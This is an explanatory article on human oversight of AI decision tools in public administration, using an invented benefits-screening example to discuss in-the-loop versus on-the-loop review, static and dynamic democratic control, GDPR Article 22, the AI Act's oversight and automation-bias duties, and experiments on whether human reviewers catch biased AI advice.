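# Human oversight of AI decisions in democratic societies: static and dynamic forms of intervention

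## What human oversight is, and when it is static or dynamic

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means monitoring an AI system with the authority to alter, stop or overrule what it does. Governments and companies use AI systems to make or prepare decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, which welfare claims look fraudulent and which posts stay online. Lawmakers have often required that a person be able to step in, as the European Union does in its AI Act for systems it classes as high-risk. In a democracy, people subject to these decisions are also supposed to have some control over how public power works, and an official who can overrule the system may or may not give them that control.

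The benefits example is an invented case in which a city council uses an AI tool to screen applications for a benefit. Each year the tool proposes 10,000 refusals, and 3,000 of these are wrong refusals, meaning that the applicant was entitled to the money. Both figures are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

Several people and institutions could do something about the 3,000. The caseworker who handles the file can decline to follow the tool. The applicant can appeal, and often knows facts that the file lacks. A court can annul the refusal, or hold that the rule behind it is unlawful. The council can change the tool's settings or switch it off. The residents elect the council and pay for the benefit, and some of them claim it.

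Real cases have had worse outcomes than the invented one. *AI under supervision* (2024), an article from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities used an AI system, also under human oversight, to look for fraud and wrongly demanded large repayments from over 20,000 parents.

### In the loop and on the loop

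Writers use the terms human "in the loop" and human "on the loop" loosely. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025), in *Humans in the loop*, apply "human in the loop" to any design that builds human oversight, intervention or collaboration into automated decision-making. HIIG extends the term to people who clean the training data before anyone uses the system. By that definition, the caseworker and the data cleaner are both humans in the loop, though only the caseworker can stop a refusal.

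Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, instead use cause and effect to distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

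Under human-in-the-loop oversight, a decision takes effect only after a person has contributed to it or approved it. For example, the council's software might hold every proposed refusal until a caseworker approves it. Under human-on-the-loop oversight, the system acts by default while a person watches and can step in. The software might send each refusal after 48 hours unless the caseworker objects. The caseworker's screen might look almost the same in both cases, but if the caseworker is off sick, every refusal goes out unreviewed under the objection rule, whereas none goes out under the approval rule.

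A required signature is a gate even when the signer never reads the file, but Baum and Laux deny that such a signature amounts to oversight. For them, an overseer is someone on the loop who is prepared and in a position to monitor the system consciously and to intervene to reduce its risks substantially. Laux's earlier paper, *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), used the term more broadly. It counted the judgement of people who take part in a decision as "first-degree" oversight, and the reviews, audits and appeals that correct it afterwards as "second-degree" oversight. This broader usage fits the definition of oversight as monitoring with authority to overrule. Under that definition, a caseworker who checks the tool's proposals and may reject them exercises oversight, whether or not the refusal also needs a signature.

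The stricter view is still useful as a warning about combining roles. A caseworker who must sign every refusal both runs the process and supervises it. Baum and Laux expect this to create conflicts of interest and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other information shows it to be wrong. Where nobody else can plausibly supervise, they suggest adding an independent overseer higher up who looks at patterns across many cases.

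Correction from outside can also come at different times. A council officer could watch refusals as the tool issues them, audit a month's worth afterwards, or set limits beforehand, such as never allowing the tool to refuse someone over a single missing document. Only an officer who acts before a refusal takes effect can spare that applicant, while an audit or a limit affects the decisions that follow. Baum and Laux count limits set in advance as correction only if the officer can revisit them after seeing how the system behaves. Otherwise, the limits are part of the system's design.

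### Static and dynamic intervention

The contrast between static and dynamic oversight comes from Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Deliberation*, a paper on AI in citizens' assemblies and similar forums. They call human-in-the-loop oversight static. In their view, it makes one operator represent society at large, and this operator often lacks the power to challenge the assumptions or values built into the system. They are also dissatisfied with society-in-the-loop, Iyad Rahwan's proposal to supplement human oversight with an agreement among all affected groups on the values a system should follow. They propose democracy-in-the-loop instead, in which citizens would repeatedly question, deliberate on and adjust an AI system while it is in use.

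Ohren and colleagues contrast static and dynamic oversight without defining either term. "Human-in-the-loop" is a poor substitute for "static", because a caseworker whose signature the council requires could also sit on the committee that rewrites the tool's rules every spring. Four questions, which are not from the paper, make the contrast more precise.

- Who may intervene?
- When may they do so?
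- What can they change: one output, a rule, the system's aim, or whether the authority uses the system at all?
- Does the intervention alter the next round of decisions?

In static intervention, the designers decide while building the system who can intervene, when, and what they can change. Dynamic intervention can change the system's rules, aims or use, and people can also revise the terms of the intervention itself, such as who takes part and how often.

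The number of wrong refusals depends heavily on what an intervener can change. Suppose that one rule in the benefits example, which refuses anyone whose stated income differs from the tax record, causes 1,000 of the 3,000 wrong refusals. A caseworker who spots all of them can correct 1,000 decisions this year, but has to do the same again next year. If the council drops the rule, wrong refusals fall to 2,000 without anyone having to spot them. However, the rule presumably also stopped some claims that deserved refusal, and the council would now pay those. A caseworker overriding the decision on a single file would not see that trade-off.

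Organisations usually spread these powers over several posts. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of oversight. Real-time oversight halts or corrects single outputs, systemic oversight redesigns or retrains the system or reorganises the work around it, and compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects one report, a governance committee restricts the AI to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead suspends its use for some conditions. A single institution can therefore hold the power both to change an output and to withdraw the system. But Gaube and colleagues assign all of this oversight to designated, trained staff and do not include patients. A council that copied the scheme could give its officials all of these powers and its residents none.

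Overseers look busy whether or not their interventions affect the system's later decisions, so it is easy to miss when they have no such effect. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. The tutors had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer wanted to establish the quality of that feedback before exposing students to changes based on it, so it was incorporated into the model only once. The tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered, even after the interface was redesigned. Faas and colleagues conclude that the problem was the oversight arrangement, because the interventions had hardly any effect for an interface to show. A benefits caseworker whose overrides are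 only archived is in much the same position, although a study of eight tutors on one course is weak evidence about benefits offices, and the researchers do not claim that their findings generalize.

Oversight can be static or dynamic to different degrees, and the same arrangement can be more static on one question than on another. Three arrangements from the benefits example show the range.

| | Who | When | What they can change | Effect on the next round |
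|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker's override | An official | Before the refusal takes effect | One output | None, unless someone collects the overrides and adjusts the tool |
| Appeal | The applicant, then a reviewer or court | After the refusal, within a deadline | Usually one output, sometimes the rule | Only if the ruling reaches the rule |
| Revisable public mandate | Residents together with the council | At each review, or earlier if they reopen it | Rules, aim, or use of the tool | New instructions, open to change at the next review |

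The override is near the static end. An appeal is somewhere in the middle, depending on the remedy. An order to pay one applicant leaves the income rule in place for everyone else, while a judgment against the rule changes thousands of later decisions. Even then, the applicant has no say over the deadline or the permitted grounds of appeal.

A revisable public mandate is the most dynamic of the three. It is a set of instructions for the tool that residents settle with the council and that lapses after, say, two years unless they renew it. Laux takes a similar idea from democratic theory when he recommends periodic mandates for AI auditors, so that the firms they inspect cannot capture them. The Brazilian city of Porto Alegre offers a larger precedent in its handling of public money. Graham Smith's *Democratic Innovations* (2009) reports that 16,600 residents took part in the city's popular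 assemblies in 2001. The process led to decisions on a significant part of the city's budget and began again the following year. A mandate that is not reopened in this way becomes more static, however many people helped write it.

Dynamic oversight can be undemocratic. A benefits director who adjusts the refusal threshold every month behind closed doors intervenes often and changes every later round, but the public has no part in it. Static oversight is not always worse, either. An applicant's right to a hearing is valuable partly because this year's council cannot easily abolish it. Ohren and colleagues themselves note that giving citizens' forums a settled legal form can make them less arbitrary and more predictable, though it may also limit experiment and criticism. The four questions describe how an arrangement works, but judging whether it is a good one requires a separate standard.

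### What democratic control should deliver

In his book, Smith judged institutions for citizen participation by the goods they realise in practice, rather than deducing the right design from a theory of democracy. *Design matters* (Smith, 2019) briefly defines the four democratic goods, and each has a fairly plain meaning for the benefits tool.

Inclusiveness requires that different social groups, particularly those that politics tends to marginalise, are present, have a say, and have their views considered equally. People who claim the benefit would have to take part, and their views would have to count as much as anyone else's. An online survey answered mostly by homeowners would not be inclusive, even if it drew many replies.

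Popular control requires that participation has a material effect at every stage, from setting the agenda to carrying out the decision. Residents do not have popular control if they can comment on the wording of refusal letters while a contract with the software supplier settles the rules. Smith reports a common complaint that authorities ignore citizens' proposals or pick the ones they like, often without explanation.

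Considered judgement means that participants learn about the issue and one another's perspectives, so the result is more than the sum of opinions they already held. Many residents might say yes if asked, with no background information, whether the council should be tougher on false claims. They might answer differently after learning that three in ten of the tool's refusals are wrong.

Transparency requires that those who take part know the conditions and the extent of their powers, and that everyone else can see enough of the process to hold it to account. For the benefits tool, that would include the rules it applies and the number of wrong refusals, if the council has tried to count them.

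Smith devised these goods for participatory budgets, citizens' assemblies and similar institutions, so applying them to the oversight of an AI system extends their use. A caseworker's override provides almost none of them but can still be well worth having. An appeal gives one person a voice but gives the public very little control. The goods are also separate from accuracy. A tool could make few errors with no public control over it, and a well-informed public could knowingly accept more wrong refusals to save money. The democratic argument for allowing the public that choice is that somebody always decides how many errors are tolerable, and those who bear the consequences should have a part in the decision, though anyone who cares only about the 3,000 will find the outcome perverse.

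### Two questions about citizens and AI

Writing on AI and democracy often confuses the question of whether citizens can control an AI system that makes decisions about them, such as the benefits tool, with the question of whether AI tools improve discussions among citizens. Whether a panel of residents has the authority to switch off the benefits tool does not depend on whether the panel uses a language model to summarise its debates.

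Ohren and colleagues write mainly about AI tools for discussion in mini-publics, which are groups of citizens, usually chosen by lot to mirror the population, that deliberate with information and facilitation. Language models can translate, summarise background material, sort opinions into clusters and draft statements of consensus. This could lower the cost of good deliberation, which takes a great deal of skilled labour. But the researchers worry that participants will lose the ability to scrutinise material that a model has selected for them. They tried out democracy-in-the-loop in four workshops, using a chatbot that aided discussion but made no decisions about anybody. Judging whether residents could govern a benefits tool would therefore require evidence from systems that make decisions, even if the chatbot worked well as a discussion aid.

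The two questions overlap when software influences who takes part. Ohren and colleagues cite Alnemr's account of the Global Assembly, where a selection algorithm excluded, on grounds of fairness, participants from Pacific Island states, which are among the places that climate change affects most. A tool for organising a discussion had made a decision about people, and somebody needed the authority to overrule it.

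## An official reviews each decision: how it works and what the law requires

In the benefits example, the caseworker is usually the last person who can stop a wrong refusal before it reaches the applicant. The number of wrong refusals they stop depends on what the screen shows them, how long they have to review each case, and how much doubt they need before they overrule the tool. European law regulates parts of this process, though fewer than the term "human oversight" might suggest.

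### One review, step by step

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as an observe-think-act loop. People monitor a system, assess the risk in what they see, decide what to do and intervene, then monitor the effects. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish the task layer, where the AI system and its users do the work, from the oversight layer, where people monitor and correct that work. One person can work in both layers, as the caseworker does.

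Suppose the tool proposes to refuse a cleaner with two jobs because her stated income differs from her tax record. One of her employers reported her wages late, so the refusal would be wrong.

To check the tool's proposal, the caseworker needs to see more than "refuse" and a risk score. If the screen also shows both income figures, their dates and the rule the tool applied, the caseworker can see that the tax figure is three months old. Gaube and colleagues warn that monitoring gets worse when such cues are hidden, delayed or scattered across systems, as they would be if the cleaner's payslips were in another department's database.

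The caseworker then has to notice the old date, which takes time and attention. At ten minutes per file, reviewing 10,000 proposed refusals a year takes about 1,670 hours, or roughly one full-time post. At half an hour per file, it takes about three posts. Gaube and colleagues add that people are bad at long stretches of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting outputs quickly.

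Noticing the date does not settle the case, because the cleaner might also have understated her income. The caseworker's experience, prior beliefs and view of how much harm each mistake would do all affect how they read the evidence. Clear standards for what counts as an error help, as does feedback on how earlier decisions turned out, because caseworkers have little to learn from without it.

The caseworker needs the authority, skill and willingness to override the tool. Overriding it must also be practical. If accepting a refusal takes one click while overriding it takes a form and a manager's approval, the office has made it easier to agree with the tool. Sharing oversight does not necessarily help. When Gaube and colleagues wrote down everyone's role in a hiring example, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other.

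Finally, the caseworker records a reason. "Employer reported late" is more useful than "overridden", because a colleague responsible for the whole system can count how often late reporting causes refusals and ask for a change to the income rule. Gaube and colleagues want overseers to pass on risks they cannot fix themselves.

An office could complete all these steps on every file and still achieve little. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), similarly calls human involvement "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out the irony that organisations often buy an AI system because they expect it to decide better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.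 Training reviewers or showing them the system's confidence sometimes helps, but Sterz and colleagues found the evidence for both inconsistent.

### Catching errors and creating new ones

A reviewer can err by letting a wrong refusal stand or by overturning a correct one. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing both errors with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from background noise. In the benefits example, the signal is a wrong refusal. Overturning one is a hit, and letting it stand is a miss. Overturning a correct refusal is a false alarm, and the council then pays someone who was not entitled to the benefit.

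The theory distinguishes the caseworker's sensitivity from their decision threshold, which a simple count of mistakes does not separate. Sensitivity is how well the caseworker can tell wrong refusals from right ones. The decision threshold is how much evidence of an error the caseworker requires before overriding. Langer and colleagues call the tendency to set this threshold high or low "response bias", and they expect features of the task, the system and the person to affect both sensitivity and the threshold.

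In the standard version of the model, every file has a score for how wrong the refusal looks to the caseworker. The scores of right refusals form a bell curve. The scores of wrong refusals form another of the same width, centred further up the scale. The caseworker overrides every refusal whose score exceeds the threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

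d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and smaller proportions become negative numbers.

Suppose the caseworker overturns 20% of the 3,000 wrong refusals and 2% of the 7,000 correct ones. That corrects 600 decisions, introduces 140 new errors and leaves 2,400 wrong refusals in place. Sensitivity is the difference between z(0.20), which is −0.84, and z(0.02), which is −2.05, or about 1.21.

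If a manager responds to the 2,400 by telling the caseworker to be more suspicious, but provides no new information, the threshold falls while sensitivity stays at 1.21. To catch half of the wrong refusals, the caseworker must then accept a false-alarm rate of about 11.3% (z = −1.21), wrongly overturning about 790 correct refusals. The table extends the calculation to an even more suspicious caseworker.

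| Wrong refusals caught | Corrected | Right refusals spoiled | Wrong refusals left | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no review) | 0 | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 20% | 600 | 140 | 2,400 | 2,540 |
| 50% | 1,500 | about 790 | 1,500 | about 2,290 |
| 80% | 2,400 | about 2,490 | 600 | about 3,090 |

Reviewers who become more vigilant without better information correct more wrong decisions but also spoil more right ones, and the balance worsens as vigilance increases. Going from 20% to 50% corrects 900 more decisions and spoils 650 more, so total errors fall. Going from 50% to 80% corrects another 900 but spoils about 1,700 more, leaving the office with more errors than if nobody had reviewed anything.

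Whether the trade is worth making depends on how bad each error is. If refusing a family the money it needs for rent is three times as bad as paying someone who did not qualify, the 80% row is the best of the four. That weighting cannot be derived from signal detection theory, so unless the council decides on one, each caseworker applies their own.

What the screen shows in the first step of the review matters because better information lets the office reduce one type of error without increasing the other. If access to payslips raised the caseworker's sensitivity from 1.21 to 2.0, they could correct about 1,440 wrong refusals while still overturning only 140 correct decisions.

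These figures come from an idealised model, and real evidence may not fall into two neat curves. The council would also struggle to measure its caseworkers' hit rate. Its records would show 740 overrides and 9,260 acceptances, but not that 600 of the overrides were correct and 2,400 of the acceptances were mistakes. To estimate the hit rate, someone would have to re-examine a random sample of files, including accepted ones that nobody has complained about.

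### When European data law treats the human role as real

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

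The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. The leading judgment on this is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates a score for how likely a person is to repay, and a bank then decides whether to lend. A court in Wiesbaden asked whether the score itself could be an automated decision.

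The Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the fact that carried most weight was that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Bank staff may have been involved, but they were following the score. The Court also read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, so the rule applies even if the person affected never invokes it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains.

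By the same reasoning, a caseworker's approval would not by itself show that a person had decided the cleaner's claim. The caseworker in the example who catches 20% of wrong refusals follows the tool in 92.6% of files. It is unclear whether that counts as "almost all". The rate of agreement is also an imperfect test, because a perfect reviewer would agree 99% of the time with a tool that made only 100 mistakes in 10,000 proposals. A court would need to know how often the caseworker agreed with the tool, what they looked at and what they could have changed.

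Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, think the required level of human involvement is still unclear, and that it is almost impossible to prove from outside that a person really made a decision. So although SCHUFA rules out the crudest evasion, in which an employee adds nothing to the decision, there is still plenty of room to argue about whether a caseworker who reads each file for two minutes is involved enough.

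As of 10 November 2026, the EU had not amended Article 22, but a proposal to do so was pending. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law, would no longer frame the article as a right not to be subject to automated decisions. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that this would weaken what is now a prohibition with limited exceptions.

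National governments agreed on a negotiating position for the wider package on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations start only once the European Parliament agrees on its own position, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary of the governments' position, does not mention Article 22 among the GDPR changes, so it is hard to predict what will happen to the Commission's rewrite of that article.

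Quebec's legislature left out the GDPR's exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and consent, as Mondaq's *Algorithmic scoring and the CJEU decision on SHUFA* points out. A customer in Quebec who agrees to an automated decision therefore keeps a protection that a European customer may lose. But the protection is milder, because Quebec allows organisations to make such decisions as long as they inform the person. After the decision, the person can put their case to an employee able to review the outcome, but no review is required unless they do.

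### What the AI Act adds

Article 22 of the GDPR concerns whether a person took part in a decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether a person can oversee the system properly. Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to make up 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market. These include AI in certain regulated products and AI for listed uses such as education, credit scoring and public services, so a benefits tool would probably count as high-risk.

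Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Article 26(2) separately requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In the benefits example, the software supplier is the provider and the city council is the deployer. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, notes that the overseer of a tool that advises professionals will typically be the professional who uses it. At the council, that is the caseworker.

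The Act's stated purpose for oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, find three further reasons in the academic literature for involving a human, all related to fairness. A person may correct the system's biases, be held accountable for errors when the system cannot be liable, and respond with empathy to circumstances missing from the data. They conclude that the Act only partly supports these aims. The gaps they identify include a lack of rules on how organisations should arrange oversight and how long it should last.

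The second of these reasons can backfire. If the council names the caseworker as the responsible overseer but gives them two minutes per file and no access to payslips, the caseworker is mostly there to take the blame. Gaube and colleagues regard this as the most serious failure of badly designed oversight, because people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so, while everyone else believes the system is under control.

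Providers may also avoid Article 14 altogether. A system for a listed use does not count as high-risk if its provider judges, before selling it, that it meets one of several conditions and poses no significant risk of harm. One condition covers tools that are not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may rely too heavily even on a tool intended only as support, and that no authority checks the provider's judgement in advance.

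Meeting the AI Act's requirements would not necessarily satisfy the GDPR either. EU data protection authorities suggested in 2021 that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22. Laux and Ruschemeier disagree, citing SCHUFA. The AI Act regulates how the provider designs the system and how the deployer staffs it, whereas the Court in SCHUFA looked at the whole process of granting a loan. A council could train its caseworkers and warn them about automation bias, yet still run a process in which the tool's output determines the decision.

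For now, the council has to comply only with the GDPR. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, reports in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026) that the EU adopted a separate omnibus law on AI in July 2026, which entered into force on 27 July. The law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until December 2027, nobody can enforce Article 14 against the supplier of a benefits tool.

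### Why the duty to guard against automation bias is hard to enforce

Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU legislation that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias, and the Act names no other psychological bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will assume a warning in the user manual is enough. They argue that it is not, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a warning that changes nobody's behaviour does not achieve that.

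The duty also falls on the software supplier, which controls only some of the causes of automation bias. The supplier designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the council sets the workload, selects and trains the staff, and decides whether anyone will ask them to justify their decisions, all of which can also affect the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers such as the council should share the duty to the extent that they control the causes. They think Article 26(2) can plausibly be read this way, although it never mentions automation bias.

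Naming only this bias could also push reviewers too far the other way. A supplier worried about liability might design the screen to encourage doubt, which would lower the caseworker's threshold and move the office down the table above. There would be fewer wrong refusals but more spoiled decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest the focus on one bias may reflect a choice to tolerate human mistakes as long as power does not shift to machines. That choice is defensible for a benefits office, where over-correction mostly costs public money, but harder to defend where a mistaken override injures somebody.

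Suppose the cleaner appeals and her lawyer claims that the caseworker fell for automation bias. The lawyer cannot establish this from one accepted refusal, because the caseworker may instead have weighed the evidence and got it wrong, or never had the payslips. Researchers usually establish a bias through experiments with many decisions, and Laux and Ruschemeier expect re-enacting an oversight process after the event to be too slow and expensive for most disputes. They think expert testimony is the most practical evidence. An expert could examine, for instance, what the caseworker had learned about the bias and whether the time stamps suggest that they were paying attention.

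Regulators who check an office in advance face a similar problem. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which need a lot of resources because people oversee AI in so many settings.

Even a well-funded test can show that a caseworker wrongly followed the tool only if someone knows what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier use a hiring example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker to show how quickly the right decision becomes contentious. The provider of a recruitment tool promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool proposes interviews for four men and three women. The women's selection rate of 30% is 75% of the men's 40%, which is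 below the promised minimum.

An overseer who lets the list stand might have deferred to the machine, or might have looked at the candidates and judged the process fair. The provider's limit is not enough to tell which, because EU non-discrimination law has relied more on context and judicial judgement than on a fixed statistical threshold. Anyone measuring how well overseers detect unfairness must first choose a standard of unfairness, and the provider, the employer and a court may choose different ones.

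So far in the benefits example, everyone has agreed which 3,000 refusals are wrong. Suppose the tool also refuses 500 people because it treats flatmates who share their bills as couples, and the caseworker accepts all of these refusals. The caseworker was right to accept them if the law allows that treatment. Otherwise, the number of wrong refusals rises to 3,500 and the caseworker's hit rate drops from 20% to about 17%, although they have done nothing differently. Only a court or the legislature can decide which number is correct, and it may do so years after the reviews.

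For these reasons, Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the AI Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with research on the causes of automation bias and its remedies. Such a standard would give inspectors something to check, even though it would not resolve disputes about entitlement. For example, an inspector can establish that a caseworker had ninety seconds per file and no access to payslips without first deciding who counts as a couple.

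## Whether reviewers catch the errors

The benefits example assumes that the caseworker catches 20% of wrong refusals, a figure chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Real offices struggle to measure what share of errors their reviewers catch, so researchers run experiments in which they already know the right answer or have built a known bias into the advice. Several of these experiments concern hiring and lending, where the error is usually discrimination. Discrimination is harder to spot in a single file than an out-of-date tax record.

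### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether professionals would resist a discriminatory AI tool and accept a fair one (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added sets of four numbers for five minutes and got an average of 61 sums right. Each also received a loan of 100 points, which the researchers tripled to 300, and could repay any amount. They repaid 108 points on average.

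The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well at the sums and who would repay. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which lowered accuracy in the lending task from about 92% to 85%. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a shorter conference paper by the same team, warns that they had no separate test data, so the models may be less reliable than these figures suggest.

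Finally, 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals each made twelve choices between two applicants. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. 460 decided alone, 474 saw advice from a fair model and 477 saw advice from a generic one. The generic models strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic model could lead them to discriminate and showed them which kinds of applicant it favoured, which is about as clear a warning as a benefits caseworker could expect.

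The professionals followed both kinds of advice at the same low rate. Even when a tool rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The table shows how the chosen applicants performed and how applicants would have performed if the professionals had always followed the advice.

| | Lending: points repaid | Hiring: correct sums |
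|---|---|---|
| Professionals alone | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Professionals with fair advice | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Fair advice, always followed | 114.9 | 61.2 |
| Professionals with generic advice | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Generic advice, always followed | 119.8 | 64.8 |

Professionals working alone did no better than they would have by picking applicants at random, and advice did not improve their results. The discriminatory tool gave the more profitable advice, so participants had a financial reason to follow it and an ethical reason not to. These motives may have partly cancelled out, and some participants may have cared about fairness even though they followed the two tools equally.

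Although the professionals often ignored the generic tool, it still changed whom they chose. Working alone, they slightly preferred women. Gaudeul and colleagues' regression implies that they chose a woman over an otherwise identical man about 54% of the time. With the fair tool this preference disappeared, and with the generic tool it became a preference for men. The reversal came mainly from male professionals.

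The same regression implies that German professionals working alone chose an Italian over an otherwise identical German about 44% of the time, while Italian professionals chose the two about equally often. The generic tool made both groups less likely to choose Italian applicants, and the effect was larger for the Italian professionals. The fair tool's model excluded nationality, but using it did not reduce the Germans' preference for German applicants, so nationality still affected their decisions.

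The researchers had also asked the professionals beforehand which kinds of applicant they favoured. Those who said they preferred women or Italians were more likely to choose them, and the link was about equally strong with fair advice, generic advice or none. This eases the worry that prejudiced people could use a fair tool's unbiased prediction as a baseline and then discriminate more precisely. It also complicates the team's conclusion that people overrode the fair tool to suit their preferences, because they seem to have applied much the same preferences with or without it.

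Gaudeul and colleagues describe this behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine, rather than automation bias. Making overseers aware of automation bias, as the AI Act requires, would therefore have addressed a tendency these professionals mostly did not show. Asking them about their own behaviour would not have helped much either. They rated the two tools as equally fair, despite what the researchers had told them, and those who said they had relied on a tool were no more likely to have followed it.

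Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest why knowing about a bias did not lead them to resist it. They generally saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One German banker asked whose perspective he was supposed to take and said that a bank exists "to make money, not to help people". Participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and feedback on how decisions had turned out. They thought they were better than AI at judging "soft" qualities such as interview performance.

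The thirteen volunteers may not be typical of the 1,411 professionals, and the experiment differed greatly from ordinary work. The professionals knew six facts about each applicant and could not read a CV or ask a question. Their failure to beat chance may therefore reflect how little information they had more than how well HR staff judge candidates. They also made their own choice between two people, whereas the caseworker receives a proposed refusal and has to decide whether to overturn it.

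### Why some reviewers follow and others do not

Other experiments have found much greater deference. Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, had people play hiring managers and choose between two candidates 60 times. Participants made the first 20 and last 20 choices unaided. For the middle 20, they received recommendations from a supposed AI assistant, which was really a simple script. When a man and a woman competed, the script always recommended the man to some participants and always recommended the woman to others.

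Participants followed the assistant 70% of the time when the candidates had comparable qualifications. Only 8 of 294 participants noticed the gender bias, though that count may be a little low because it comes from an optional written answer at the end of the study.

Kuhl and Bush, unlike the Joint Research Centre team, gave no warning about bias, which may explain part of the difference between 70% and 55%. The candidates were also closely matched, so following the assistant in any one case was reasonable, and the bias was visible only in the pattern of recommendations across the 14 mixed pairs. A caseworker who checks refusals one at a time would likewise struggle to notice that a tool is slightly harsher on, say, applicants with foreign names.

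The assistant also influenced choices after people stopped using it. In the last 20 choices, people who had seen only recommendations leaned towards the gender that the assistant had favoured. People who had also seen explanations, such as that a candidate with better education would have been recommended, leaned towards the other gender, so the explanations replaced one gender bias with another.

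Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, separated automation bias from selective adherence, two tendencies that these experiments often mix. Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, two with citizens (605 and 904 participants) and one with 1,345 civil servants. In all three, participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than the same prediction from a human expert.

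The 904 citizens in the experiment did show selective adherence, to the same degree whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert, but the civil servants did not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, then recent, had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the officials' result may not last, or hold in countries without such a scandal. The comparison between algorithms and experts also cannot rule out that people trust both equally and too much.

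*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), is the usual reference on accuracy more generally. It is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two did alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining them tended to help when the people were more accurate than the AI and to hurt when the AI was more accurate.

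The lending results above fit this pattern. Bankers alone earned 109 points, bankers with the generic tool earned 110, and the tool alone would have earned 120. A council should therefore find out whether its caseworkers or its tool makes fewer mistakes alone before assuming that review will improve decisions. The experiments in the meta-analysis predate today's AI systems, though, so their average is a poor guide to how large the loss would be now.

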